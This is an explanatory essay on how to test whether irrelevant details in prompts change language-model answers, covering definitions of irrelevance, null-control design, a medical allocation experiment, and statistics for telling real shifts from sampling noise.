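# Irrelevant information in prompts: how to test whether it sways a language model, and how to filter it out

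## When a piece of information has no bearing on a question

A large language model is a program that writes replies to text, and its replies can change because of details that have nothing to do with the question. Requests often include such details. Suppose a hospital uses a model to help choose between two treatments. The request describes the patient's illness, gives each treatment's success rate, and mentions that the patient's file number is odd, which has no bearing on the choice. If the model recommends the first treatment more often for odd numbers than for even ones, an irrelevant detail is influencing its recommendations, and probably nobody at the hospital will notice. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on medical allocation that used odd and even case numbers as a check.

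The prompt is the whole text that a model receives. Everything in it besides the question is context, such as patient data, documents from a search, earlier messages, and stored facts about the user. Much of this comes from other software, and the person who asks the question may never see it.

A model's reply to an identical prompt can also vary from one run to the next. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The recommendation can therefore differ between runs, unless the operator has set the program always to take the most probable token. So it makes more sense to speak of the probability that a model recommends the first treatment than of its recommendation. If that probability is 0.7, twenty runs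 will produce about 14 recommendations of the first treatment, though 12 or 16 would not be unusual.

### What irrelevance means

The standard definition is about a century old. John Maynard Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, called a piece of evidence irrelevant to a conclusion if the conclusion is exactly as probable with the evidence as without it. In modern notation, evidence E is irrelevant to a claim H, given background knowledge K, when

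P(H | E, K) = P(H | K)

The upright bar means "given". Here H might be "the first treatment is better for this patient", E "the file number is odd", and K everything else in the request together with general medical knowledge. E has a bearing on the question when the two sides differ. Both sides are probabilities that the evidence warrants, which are distinct from the probability that a model gives a certain answer. A test checks whether adding E changes the probability of the model's answer when the warranted probability stays the same.

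Keynes drew two consequences from the definition that are useful later. If E is irrelevant to H, so is the negation of E. For example, if an odd file number has no bearing on the treatment, neither does an even one. Irrelevance is also symmetric, so if knowing the file number doesn't help choose the treatment, knowing the right treatment doesn't help guess the file number.

Whether a fact is irrelevant depends on both the question and what else is known. A patient's file number has no bearing on the choice of drug, but it may determine which of two cabinets holds the paper record. To show the role of background knowledge, Keynes imagined an urn of black and white balls. Colour makes no difference to which ball comes out when someone draws by hand, but it matters a great deal to someone who draws with a magnet and knows that the black balls are iron and the white ones tin. The file number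 could likewise become relevant to the choice of drug. If the hospital had once run a trial in which only patients with odd numbers received a certain drug, an odd number would suggest that this patient had already taken it.

A text can share a topic with a question and still have no bearing on it. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that stores its users' preferences and looks them up when a request comes in. A user asks for audio to fall asleep to. The lookup finds a stored preference for music with a strong rhythm, because both texts concern things to listen to, and the model may then recommend fast tracks. The user does like such music, but that doesn't indicate what will help them fall asleep.

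The opposite mistake is to discard a fact because it is useless alone. Suppose two bits are each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the question is whether their sum is odd. The probability is 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 after learning either bit alone, since the other could still be 0 or 1. Learning both bits settles the question. By the formula, the first bit is irrelevant unless K includes the second, in which case it determines the answer. Someone who deletes every item in a patient's records that contributes nothing alone could likewise delete items that answer the question only in combination.

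Krämer's *A hyperintensional criterion of irrelevance* (2016) uses a case with the same structure, two coins and the hypothesis that they match, to argue that the standard definition lets an inquirer discard too much. The definition also fails when one part of the evidence supports a claim and another part counts against it. In an example Krämer takes from the philosopher Ken Gemes, someone rolls two dice, and the claim is that the first came up odd and the second even, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The evidence is that the first die shows 1 and the second shows 1, 3, 5 or 6. The first half of the claim is now certain, but the probability of the second half has fallen to 1/4, because only one of the four remaining numbers is even, so the probability of the whole claim is still 1/4. The formula therefore classes the evidence as irrelevant, though no sensible person would ignore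 it.

Keynes had seen this difficulty and offered a stricter definition, under which evidence is irrelevant only if nothing that follows from it, and did not already follow from the background, would change the probability of the conclusion. This definition is safer for work with language models. For example, a medical note may contain an encouraging finding and a discouraging one that cancel out. If a model gives the first too much weight and changes its answer, it isn't responding to irrelevant text, because each finding matters on its own.

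### When only the decision matters

An operator who cares about the final choice and not the exact probabilities can use a weaker condition. Evidence is irrelevant to a decision if the best option stays the same whatever the evidence turns out to be, even if some probabilities change. *The medium, the message and the measure*, a review of telehealth, states the principle in economic terms, putting the value of information at zero whenever it leads to no change.

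Doctors, for example, often use a treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating a patient is better than not treating them. This threshold is central to how *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* values a diagnostic test. Suppose the threshold is 20% and a patient has a 2% chance of the disease. A test detects 80% of true cases and correctly clears 80% of healthy people. A positive result raises the probability to about 7.5%, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.5%. Both are below 20%, so the test has no bearing on whether to treat the patient, even though it changes the probability of disease.

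Information that is irrelevant in this way can become relevant if the starting probability is different or more evidence arrives. For a patient who starts at 15%, the same positive result raises the probability to about 41%, and treatment becomes the better option. Treatment would also become the better option for the 2% patient after a second positive result from an independent test of the same quality, which would raise the probability to about 25%. As with the two bits, the two results together would change the decision even though neither would alone.

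The two definitions require different behaviour from a model. Researchers measure shifts, which are changes in the probability that the model gives a certain answer, and flips, which are changes in its top recommendation. An odd file number should cause neither a shift nor a flip. A weak test result may properly raise the model's estimate of the probability of disease, but it should not flip the recommendation from no treatment to treatment.

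In American federal courts, evidence is relevant under Rule 401 (*Test for Relevant Evidence*) if it has any tendency to make a fact more or less probable and that fact matters in deciding the lawsuit. This is a lower bar than the decision-level definition, since a fact can matter to a case without changing the verdict.

### Five kinds of context

Experiments need a rougher classification that a researcher can apply to a sentence without working out probabilities. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe a division into five kinds of context as already standard. They illustrate it with the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", and measured how much putting each kind before that sentence raised or lowered the model's score for "Berlin".

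| Kind of context | Relation to the question | Example | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | Supports the right answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual | Contradicts it with a rival answer | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |
| Related | Shows a similar case | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant | Coherent but from an unrelated subject | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
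| Random | A stray word with no message | "Calculator." | −0.2 |

The score is the raw number that the model computes for each token before converting the scores into probabilities. A drop of 1.1 cuts a token's weight to about a third. "Berlin" may still be the most probable token after that, so a lower score does not by itself mean a wrong answer. But a remark about computers should have no effect. A longer one, about computers performing mathematical simulations efficiently, lowered the score by 2.3, nearly as much as the false statement about Munich did.

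The row for related context shows where this classification differs from the formal definition. The fact that Paris is the capital of France is no evidence about Germany, but it does show that the writer wants the text to continue with the name of a city, which is useful to a program that completes text. A model that responds to text with no bearing on the facts may therefore be responding reasonably to what the text reveals about the task.

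The labels can also mean different things in different papers. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the question is what colour mangoes are on the inside. The related context is a statement that bananas are white inside, the irrelevant one names the capital of Canada, and the random one is the single word "Promotion". The counterfactual context is the false statement that bananas are green inside, which contains no competing answer about mangoes. The sentence about Munich, by contrast, directly contradicts the right answer about Germany. Results for "counterfactual context" in the two papers therefore measure somewhat different things.

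### Why mention it, if it does not matter?

One serious objection to treating every response to irrelevant text as an error is that people seldom mention things for no reason. Grice (1975) argued in *Logic and Conversation* that conversation is cooperative and that listeners expect speakers to follow certain maxims. One of these, the maxim of relation, is "Be relevant." For example, a person mixing a cake does not expect a helper to hand over a good book, or even an oven cloth before it is needed. In another example, someone asks how a friend is doing in a new job at a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener will immediately wonder what the speaker means by the remark about prison. Grice also noted that too much information can mislead, because hearers may look for a point in the excess.

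If listeners are right to reason like this, then being told a fact is itself evidence. Write T for the event that someone chose to mention E. The file number may be irrelevant, so that P(H | E, K) = P(H | K), while P(H | E, T, K) is different, because the speaker presumably had a reason to mention it. Gibson and colleagues raise this explanation for some of their results and compare it to the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show host who knows where the prize is opens a door with nothing behind it. The host's choice of that door gives the contestant more information than the empty space does.

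There is evidence that people give information less weight when they have no reason to think that anybody selected it for them. Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1987), in *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, told 44 German students that a man came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and gave them a short description of him that was of little help in telling which he was. When the description came from a psychologist, the students put the probability that he was an engineer at 76% on average. When the same sentences came from a computer that had supposedly picked them at random from the psychologists' files, the average fell to 40%, much closer to the 30% implied by the make-up of the group.

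That result needs some caution because each group had only eleven students, and the pattern reversed when the experimenters presented the task as a problem in statistics. The figures were then 55% for a description by an unnamed researcher and 74% for the computer's selection. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = .10), though the researchers suggest that students thinking statistically took a random selection to be representative. The description also wasn't strictly irrelevant, since the man enjoyed mathematical puzzles and working on his house, which fits many people's picture of an engineer. The experiment shows that the source of a weak clue affects how much people make of it, but it doesn't show that people respond to facts with no bearing at all.

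The maxim of relation only partly excuses a model that is swayed by an irrelevant detail. If a person typed the request by hand and went out of their way to include an unusual detail, the model can fairly consider why. But including an odd file number suggests only that the number matters somehow, not which treatment it favours. A sensible listener might ask what the number signifies, or become less confident. To justify consistently leaning towards the first treatment, the model would need a further reason to connect odd numbers with that treatment, which the maxim does not provide.

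That excuse does not apply when nobody chose to include the detail. Hospital software may print every field of a record, including the file number, regardless of which treatment is right. T is then irrelevant to H, and by the symmetry that Keynes pointed out, H is exactly as probable after the mention as before it. Gibson and colleagues describe ordinary cases in which staff complete partial records or standardise their format, then pass the whole file through the model again. The new material is there because someone updated a database, so its presence is not evidence about the patient.

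Automatic arrival does not always have this effect, though. If a laboratory system forwards only abnormal results, the arrival of a result shows that it is abnormal. A search engine selects passages that resemble the query, and resemblance is a weak sign of usefulness, as the sleep-audio case shows. An item's appearance is evidence about the answer unless the item was equally likely to appear whichever answer was correct.

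Often, nothing in the prompt indicates any of this, and a field that software copied in may look just like a doctor's remark. The model's response might then reflect a reasonable guess about an unknown author, but the operator, who knows how the field got there, would still have a recommendation that changed for no medical reason. Changing the prompt may be part of the remedy. The arithmetic study that began this line of work, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), tested an instruction that allowed models to ignore irrelevant information. A hospital could be more specific and state that its software attaches a file number to every request. If the model still favoured the first treatment for odd-numbered patients after that, Grice's maxim would no longer explain the preference.

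## Choosing the unrelated material and the comparison conditions

Suppose the hospital's software starts adding a line about each patient's family to the request, and the model's recommendations change. The content of the line may be the cause, but the change could also come from the longer prompt, the new kind of sentence, or the model having to answer a second time. Researchers can help separate these causes with a null control, a test condition that adds material with no bearing on the question, so any systematic change in the answer is unwarranted. They compare it both with the material they care about and with a baseline, usually the same prompt with nothing added.

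The effect of the real material then splits into two parts:

real material − baseline = (real material − null control) + (null control − baseline)

Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, used this split on competition mathematics. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved 29.1% of a set of hard problems on its own, 17.3% when the prompt also contained four wrong solutions to the problem, and 12.7% when it instead contained four solutions of similar length to other problems. The unrelated solutions lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points. The wrong solutions lowered it by no more than that, so their errors may not be what caused the drop.

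The split isolates the effect of relevant content only if the null control and the real material differ in nothing but their relevance to the question. Most of the work in building a control is getting close to this condition.

### Building a null control

A tester should first choose the question and the answer to record, because material is irrelevant only in relation to a particular question. The question should also be one where the model's answer could plausibly change. When Gibson and colleagues tried cases in which one patient had a large medical advantage, the models hardly ever switched, so a null control on such a case would show little or no effect whatever it contained.

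Having the model enter a number in a fixed form is safer than extracting its answer from prose. Gibson and colleagues had the models enter a probability for each patient this way. In free text, a scoring program can mistake an answer quoted from the added material for the model's own. Farmanfarmaian's program took the first answer it found, so a reply that mentioned a candidate's answer of 50 and then concluded 42 would have counted as 50. Farmanfarmaian generated 1,416 new replies and scored them both by the first answer and by the model's own. The harm from wrong solutions remained, but an apparent 16-point gain from showing the reasoning in mostly correct solutions, rather than only their answers, fell to less than one point.

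In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) used four of the kinds of unrelated material in the table below. One was pseudo-words, which they made by joining three to eight random letters and discarding any string that is common in English. The other three were random tokens from a model's vocabulary, random web pages, and conversations in which the model had answered other questions.

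| Added material | What it isolates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same prompt again) | Random variation between replies or, within one conversation, the effect of being asked again | Any effect of extra text |
| A sentence stating that there is no new information | The effect of receiving another message | The sentence hints that the answer should stay the same, so a steady answer may be obedience |
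| An arbitrary label, such as an odd or even file number | The effect of a new fact that distinguishes the options | Length, and whether a fact with social associations would act differently |
| Pseudo-words | Extra length with almost no meaning | The model may treat the text as corrupted |
| Random tokens | Extra length made of real words and word fragments | Stray meaningful words, in text unlike anything in normal use |
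| Unrelated web pages | Extra length in natural prose | Chance overlap with the answer, and the tone of the page |
| Unrelated questions and answers | The format of a conversation or a worked solution | The model may copy an answer or a style |
| Real-looking data about another entity or date | Format, vocabulary and plausibility | The data may have some bearing after all, or conflict with the right data |

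No single comparison in the table addresses every rival explanation, so most tests need two or three. Repeating the prompt takes little effort and is always worth including. A paraphrase baseline, which rewords the prompt without changing its meaning, is also useful because it shows how much answers change because of wording alone.

Data about another entity or date is closest to what a hospital or bank would misfile, but it is also the easiest kind of unrelated material to get wrong, because it can turn out to be relevant. Last month's blood pressure is evidence about this month's, and another patient's is irrelevant only if the prompt makes clear whose it is. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked five small open models for the code. The surrounding sentences had the same form but used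 nouns drawn at random, so some of them gave the river a different code by chance. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, accuracy was at least 97% when no sentence contradicted the right one, and between 25% and 52% when at least one did. Another patient's blood pressure reading would compete with the right one in the same way if the prompt didn't show whose it was.

### Matching and checking the material

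The control should be ordinary visible text with as many tokens as the real material. Two popular substitutes, blank spaces and filler hidden from the model, are less neutral than they look. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports tests of both, in which the hidden filler still left the gap it had occupied. Performance still fell, by at least 7.9% with 30,000 hidden tokens, which seemed to show that length alone does harm.

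Liu repeated the hiding procedure and added the missing comparison. At about 32,000 tokens, one model found the code 96% to 99% of the time when neutral filler was visible, but only 48% to 54% of the time when the same filler was hidden. Models aren't trained on such gaps, which may be why hiding text does more damage than leaving it in. On a general knowledge test, the model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. The results show that a length control should be made of visible text, but not that length is harmless in general, because these models were tiny by current standards and finding a code is easier than weighing a medical case.

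How closely the lengths must match depends on the task. Kukreja and colleagues put irrelevant prefixes of 1 to 300 tokens before simple factual sentences, and the drop in the right answer's score levelled off at around 50 tokens. A distractor (irrelevant material placed in a prompt to test whether it misleads the model) did about as much damage after the query or in the middle of it as before it. That may not hold for other tasks, so it is safer to put the control exactly where the real material goes, which takes no extra work.

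A comparison note in the same format can show whether the mere presence of a note matters. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note to trivia questions saying that a verified source endorsed a specific wrong answer. In seven of eight models, this flipped 45% to 88% of the answers that had been right. A factual note in the same format flipped at most 2.9% in the five models that received it, so the presence of a note explains very little of the effect.

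Matching can also go too far and damage the question. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of programs that repair code, used a control that kept the task and layout and replaced only a block of facts with empty content. The pilot version of this control had accidentally destroyed the task as well. Comparing the finished prompts character by character outside the replaced block would catch this kind of mistake.

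The last step is to verify that the material is irrelevant. Testers should at least search it for the answer and for words that would give the answer away. Farmanfarmaian excluded any unrelated solution whose answer happened to be right for the current problem, and *Form, Not Content?* describes an automatic check for forbidden words. Testers should also assign material to questions at random, so that it is equally likely to appear whichever answer is correct. With a label such as an odd or even number, the simplest safeguard is to run every case once with each label. Someone who knows the subject should also read a sample of complete prompts, to catch items that are relevant only in combination.

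### The medical allocation experiment

Gibson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 between March and May 2026. Each model advised a hospital about two patients with the same condition. Successful treatment would give either patient about 20 quality-adjusted life years, a unit that counts a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as less. Person A had an 85% chance of success and Person B 82.5%, so their expected benefits were 17 and 16.5 years (0.85 × 20 and 0.825 × 20), a gap of half a year. In other runs Person B's chance was 78.75%, which widened the gap to 1.25 years. The researchers instructed the models to focus on relevant clinical considerations and to divide a probability between the two patients.

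After the first answer, the researchers asked again and added one contrast, such as "Person A has no dependents. Person B is a primary caregiver." The eight contrasts covered caregiving, parenthood, income, minority background, first-generation status, military service, sex and age. The researchers combined each contrast with both gaps and with two levels of stakes, in which the hospital was deciding either who would go first or who would get the last treatment slot. They ran each model 20 times on each of the 32 combinations. Pilot runs suggested that 20 runs would be enough to estimate the average shift in the most sensitive combinations to within about 0.014, but 20 is too few to estimate precisely how often a recommendation flips in any one combination.

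Caregiving, low income and parenthood moved the probability toward Person B in all four models, although Person B was the weaker candidate on clinical grounds. GPT-5-mini's recommendation flipped to Person B in 81% of runs for caregiving and 64% for low income. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest average shift for caregiving but flipped in only 19% of runs, because it started further from recommending Person B. Sex made no meaningful difference in any model. Describing Person B as an older adult tended to move the probability toward the younger Person A.

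Person B was always both the second patient listed and the weaker one, so the researchers also ran a mirror version that gave the same attributes to Person A. GPT-5-mini then moved toward Person A in all 32 cells, which rules out a simple preference for the second name. The evidence is weaker for the other models. Kimi K2.5 reversed in 23 cells, DeepSeek V4 Flash in 18 and GPT-5.2 in 13.

The null controls used the smaller gap and the lower stakes, where the models' answers were generally easy to shift. One control added that Person A's case number was odd and Person B's even, or the reverse. Another added a statement that there was no new clinical information, and another repeated the scenario word for word. For every model and every control, the 95% confidence interval for the average shift included zero.

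So the models did not drift toward Person B whenever someone asked again or added a sentence. But an average of zero can hide shifts in opposite directions, and an interval that includes zero is compatible with a small effect. Case numbers also differ from caregiving in moral weight, not only in relevance. Many people would think it fair to let caregiving break a near tie between two patients, whatever the instructions say about clinical factors, though nobody would think so of an odd case number. A closer control would describe something personal but morally neutral, such as which patient prefers tea to coffee.

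The shifts also do not appear in every model. Gibson and colleagues briefly tested two of the eight attributes, caregiving and low income, on newer models, in the conditions most likely to produce a shift. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed no shift, and GPT-5.4-mini showed a slight one for caregiving only. The models might still respond to the other six attributes.

### Does being asked again make a fact seem relevant?

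The added sentence swayed GPT-5-mini much less when the model had no earlier answer to look back on. In a second version of the experiment, the model received the clinical facts and the added sentence together in a fresh conversation. The rise in recommendations of Person B shrank from 81 percentage points to 2.5 for caregiving, and from 64 to 2.5 for low income. The larger figures appear to pool both gaps and both levels of stakes, while the fresh conversations used only the small gap and low stakes. GPT-5-mini was easiest to move in that combination, so a comparison limited to it would probably show an even bigger difference.

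Across the four models and eight attributes, the two versions clearly differed in 16 of 32 comparisons. In 11 of those, the model moved further toward Person B when its earlier answer was in the conversation. Four of the five exceptions came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which tended to move less when its earlier answer was included.

Gibson and colleagues suggest that being asked again leads the models to read too much into the added fact. Their null controls provide some evidence against this as a general explanation. A model that treated the case number as important, without knowing which patient it favoured, might reasonably have become less sure of its answer. Person B generally started below 50%, so a loss of confidence would have shown up as an average shift toward Person B, and none appeared. The explanation works better if it is narrowed to say that a second request adds weight to a fact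 the model was already inclined to count in someone's favour.

*When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) offers some support for this from tests on models that answer yes-or-no questions about pictures. Irrelevant text usually changed more answers when the prompt introduced it as possibly related to the picture than when the prompt introduced it neutrally. Suggesting that a text is relevant can therefore increase its effect, at least when the prompt does so explicitly, whereas the medical prompts only hinted at relevance.

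The wording results are harder to interpret. When the added sentence described Person B's background as "disadvantaged", GPT-5-mini flipped in 94% of income runs, up from 68%. The researchers take this as evidence that the model infers what the person asking would prefer, because loaded wording reveals that preference. But the wording also gives a stronger reason to sympathise with that patient, which would raise the figure even if the model inferred nothing about the person asking.

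The comparison itself also has a problem, because the conversation with two requests both asks the model twice and shows it its earlier answer, while the fresh one does neither. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, and then asked again. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice from another model, which could agree, disagree or also be "xx". With no advice, Gemma 3 12B never changed its answer when the first one was visible, but did so in roughly 12% of cases when it was hidden, judging by the averages in the paper. Opposing advice changed 39% of answers when the first answer was visible and 85% when it was hidden.

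Keeping an earlier answer in view thus made Gemma less likely to change its answer, whereas three of the four medical models became more likely to change theirs. If the visible answer had the same effect on those models, something else in the conversation must have outweighed it, and the implied importance of the new fact is a good candidate. That assumption is doubtful, though, because the effect of a visible answer evidently depends on the model. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), models faced a majority who disagreed with them. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it could not, but a Llama model gave in less often with its answer hidden.

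A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve guessing anyone's intentions, would also fit. By the second request, the model has already taken the success rates into account, and the sentence about family is the only new information. In a fresh prompt, the model processes that sentence together with all the medical facts.

An experiment could separate these accounts by asking twice in every condition, showing or hiding the first answer, and varying the stated origin of the added sentence. A note that the software attaches family details to every request should shrink the shift if the models treat the added sentence as significant, but should make little difference if the sentence matters because it is new. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) describes a useful precedent for the timing, comparing cues that arrive one after another with cues that arrive together, either early or late, while giving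 the model the same opportunities to respond.

### Length mistaken for content

Few-shot prompting places worked examples before a question. It usually helps, but it can also make a model less accurate, and one might suspect that the examples distort the model's internal picture of the question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tested this idea on 12 open models that had to classify news stories and Ukrainian court decisions. The measurement used hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes while it processes a text. Ovcharov compared the hidden state h at the point of the answer with and without the examples:

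distance = 1 − cos(h without examples, h with examples)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Because the prompts with examples were five to eight times as long as those without, Ovcharov replaced the examples with random text of equal length and measured the distance again. Subtracting this second distance from the first gives what Ovcharov calls the content delta, the part of the distance that length does not account for.

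The control mattered more for some models than for others. Examples moved the hidden state of Llama 3.3 70B by 0.319, but random text moved it by 0.252, leaving a content delta of only 0.067. For Granite 8B, the distances were 0.610 and 0.087, leaving 0.523. Across the ten models with usable answers, the content delta had a correlation of 0.65 with how much the examples helped on the news task (1 would be a perfect match), while the total distance had no clear relation to it (0.20). Models that responded more to the examples' content tended to benefit more, which is the opposite of the suspicion that Ovcharov set out to test.

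That correlation is fragile, since it falls to 0.50 without Granite. Length also accounts for less of the distance than the abstract suggests. The abstract attributes 40% to 79% of the distance to length, but in the per-model figures only three of the 12 models fall in that range, and the lowest share is about 11%. Random text also differs from real examples in grammar and word frequency, as Ovcharov acknowledges, so some of the "length" effect may be a reaction to gibberish. Distances of this kind do not simply add up, because random text and real examples may push the hidden state in different directions.

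The same problem exists for recommendations. If a two-page family history shifts a treatment probability by 0.10 and two pages of unrelated prose shift it by 0.08, you can't attribute the whole 0.10 to the history's content. Testing the unrelated prose adds one condition to the experiment.

### Answer words in the unrelated text

In *The Copy Ceiling*, O'Hare (2026) studied a system that looks up notes about technical concepts and inserts them into the prompt. To test whether the content of the notes mattered, O'Hare gave a model 57 questions with different insertions, and another model graded the answers from 0 to 5. One null control inserted the notes for a different question, after checking that the two questions shared no main concepts. Another used random sections from the same collection, cut to the same length.

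All the insertions seemed to help. Compared with no notes, the right notes raised the average grade by 0.81 points, another question's notes by 0.63 and random sections by 0.60. When both had a grade, the right notes scored only 0.15 points higher than another question's notes, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.45. Taken at face value, these results would mean that almost any notes from the collection are about as good as the right ones.

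But the supposedly irrelevant notes often contained parts of the expected answers. O'Hare searched every insertion for a list of names that stood in for the expected answer. The right notes contained 86% of these names on average, another question's notes 29%, and random sections 17%. One question received "irrelevant" notes that contained 75% of its names, and only 13 of 56 such insertions had none. Ruling out shared main concepts didn't prevent this overlap, because the collection covers more than 8,000 related concepts whose names often appear in each other's entries.

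The comparison was therefore between notes containing more of the answer and notes containing less of it, so the small difference cannot show that content is unimportant. But leakage may not be the whole explanation. When O'Hare replaced the main concept names in the right notes with labels such as "Entity-1", the share of names fell to 18% and the grades did not change. The questions name their subjects, which may have made up for the missing names. The grades without notes also came from an earlier run with tighter limits on reply length, which could account for some of the apparent benefit of having any notes.

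The search that exposed the problem needs no model and takes seconds, so it is best run before the experiment. If some overlap is unavoidable, the researcher can record it for each prompt and repeat the analysis on only the prompts without overlap. Taking the control from a different subject would avoid most leaks, but it would lose the match in vocabulary and style that made the original collection attractive.

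### Material that looks out of place

The filler in a control condition can also be too easy for a model to ignore. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) tested a model on prompts that each contained many items to process. To see whether length was the problem, the researchers added filler to every item, which raised the average item length from 136 tokens to 326 and left success rates about the same. But a label in capital letters marked the filler as irrelevant. Misfiled records in a hospital have no such label, so the result is weak evidence that a model would ignore them.

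Nonsense has the same problem, though less obviously. A model may ignore random letters because they are clearly not a medical record, yet still give weight to an irrelevant blood test. Nonsense may also affect the model's answers. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports that gibberish and false mathematical statements changed some models' choices between people in moral dilemmas. GPT-5.2, which had not responded to odd and even case numbers, favoured the poor 5.4% less often when the prompt contained gibberish. The study ran many such comparisons, and a few would pass its statistical threshold by chance, but a researcher who used gibberish as the only control could not assume that it had no effect.

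Making unrelated material look as relevant as possible can mislead the model about what the material is for. Farmanfarmaian's prompt presented unrelated solutions as attempts at the current problem. The model then gave 192 wrong answers, 104 of which matched an answer from one of those solutions. Because the prompt misdescribed the solutions, the model's errors can't be attributed to irrelevant text alone.

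For the hospital, a sensible compromise is a routine note about another patient, under that patient's own name, placed where notes normally appear. It looks like ordinary data, and nothing in the prompt claims that it concerns the decision. The hospital could also test pseudo-words of the same length as a comparison. If the note changes recommendations and the pseudo-words do not, the pseudo-words may have been harmless only because they looked strange, and the hospital has reason to worry that ordinary notes in its records could sway the model.

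## Telling a real shift from ordinary variation in the answers

Suppose the hospital runs one patient's case 20 times without the line about the family and 20 times with it. The model recommends the first treatment in 14 runs without the line and in 10 runs with it. The rate has fallen from 70% to 50%, but both figures depend partly on luck, because the program draws each reply at random. The standard error, which indicates how far an estimate typically strays from the truth by chance, is

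√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.15

or about 15 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so these runs are compatible with anything from a fall of 50 points to a rise of 10. They show very little. If the hospital found the same two rates over 200 runs each, the standard error would be about 5 points, and the interval would run from a fall of 29 points to a fall of 11. The line about the family would then clearly have made a difference.

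### Why luck does not always cancel out

A proper test covers many patients. If the hospital averages their shifts with the plus and minus signs kept, random variation mostly cancels, since it raises some patients' rates and lowers others'. But real shifts in opposite directions cancel too. To measure how much individual recommendations move, the hospital would therefore drop the signs and average the sizes of the changes, but then random variation no longer cancels either.

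Random sampling alone can produce a large apparent change in a model's answers. Suppose the added text has no effect, and the model's true rate of recommending the first treatment is 0.7 for every patient. With 20 runs per condition, the rates observed with and without the text will still differ by 12 points per patient on average. A hospital that reported an average change of 12 points would therefore be reporting chance. The apparent change that random sampling produces when the added text has no effect is called the noise floor.

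Testing more patients gives a more precise estimate of a number that is still too high, because it does not lower the floor. More runs per patient do lower it, but slowly, and 200 runs per condition bring it down to just under 4 points. The floor also depends on how consistent the model's answers are. It is zero when the model always gives the same answer and highest when the true rate is 0.5.

### Five measures of change

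In the table below, the shift for one question is the rate of a given answer with the added text minus the rate without it.

| Measure | Calculation | What it picks up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | Average of the shifts, keeping their signs | A consistent push in one direction | Opposite shifts cancel |
| Flip rate | Share of questions whose answer differs between conditions | Changes in the outcome | Misses smaller changes and counts random ones |
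| Instability | Average size of the shifts, ignoring their signs | Changes in either direction | Above zero even when nothing happened |
| Worst-tail degradation | Average fall among the 10% of questions that fell most | Harm concentrated in a few cases | Tends to select unlucky questions |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Distance between the two sets of answer probabilities | Changes too small to alter the top answer | Does not show direction |

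If four patients' shifts are +20, −20, +10 and −10 points, the mean shift is zero and the instability is 15 points. Zhang and colleagues introduced instability and worst-tail degradation for questions with a known right answer, so their shifts are changes in how often the model answers correctly. When nobody knows the right answer, a hospital could instead track how often the model gives the recommendation that was most common at baseline.

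Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two lists of probabilities, P and Q, through their midpoint M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence between two lists of answer probabilities runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no answer in common. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose probability of answering yes falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The top answer is still yes, so there is no flip, but the divergence is about 0.02. In the paper's simulations, this measure detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed. It works best with the model's own token probabilities, which some companies do not provide. Without them, testers have to estimate the probabilities from repeated runs.

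The flip rate is the easiest measure to misread. A tester who collects one reply per condition will count many flips that are pure chance, since a model with a rate of 0.7 disagrees with itself in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of pairs of runs. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show exactly how a real effect adds to this for a choice between two answers:

expected flip rate = average self-disagreement in the two conditions + shift²

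Even a large shift adds little to the flip rate, because the shift is squared. If the added text raises a rate from 0.6 to 0.8, self-disagreement is 48% without the text and 32% with it, which averages 40%. The 20-point shift adds only 4 points, for a flip rate of 44%. That is lower than the 48% self-disagreement without the text, so a tester who measured self-disagreement only in that condition might conclude that the text had no effect.

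Counting the direction of the flips avoids this problem. If the text has no effect, flips should go each way about equally often. If the answers for 30 different patients flip, and 24 of those flips are towards the second treatment, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about once in 700 experiments. This comparison is called McNemar's test, and it needs only one reply per patient in each condition. It can miss effects that shift the answers for different patients in opposite directions.

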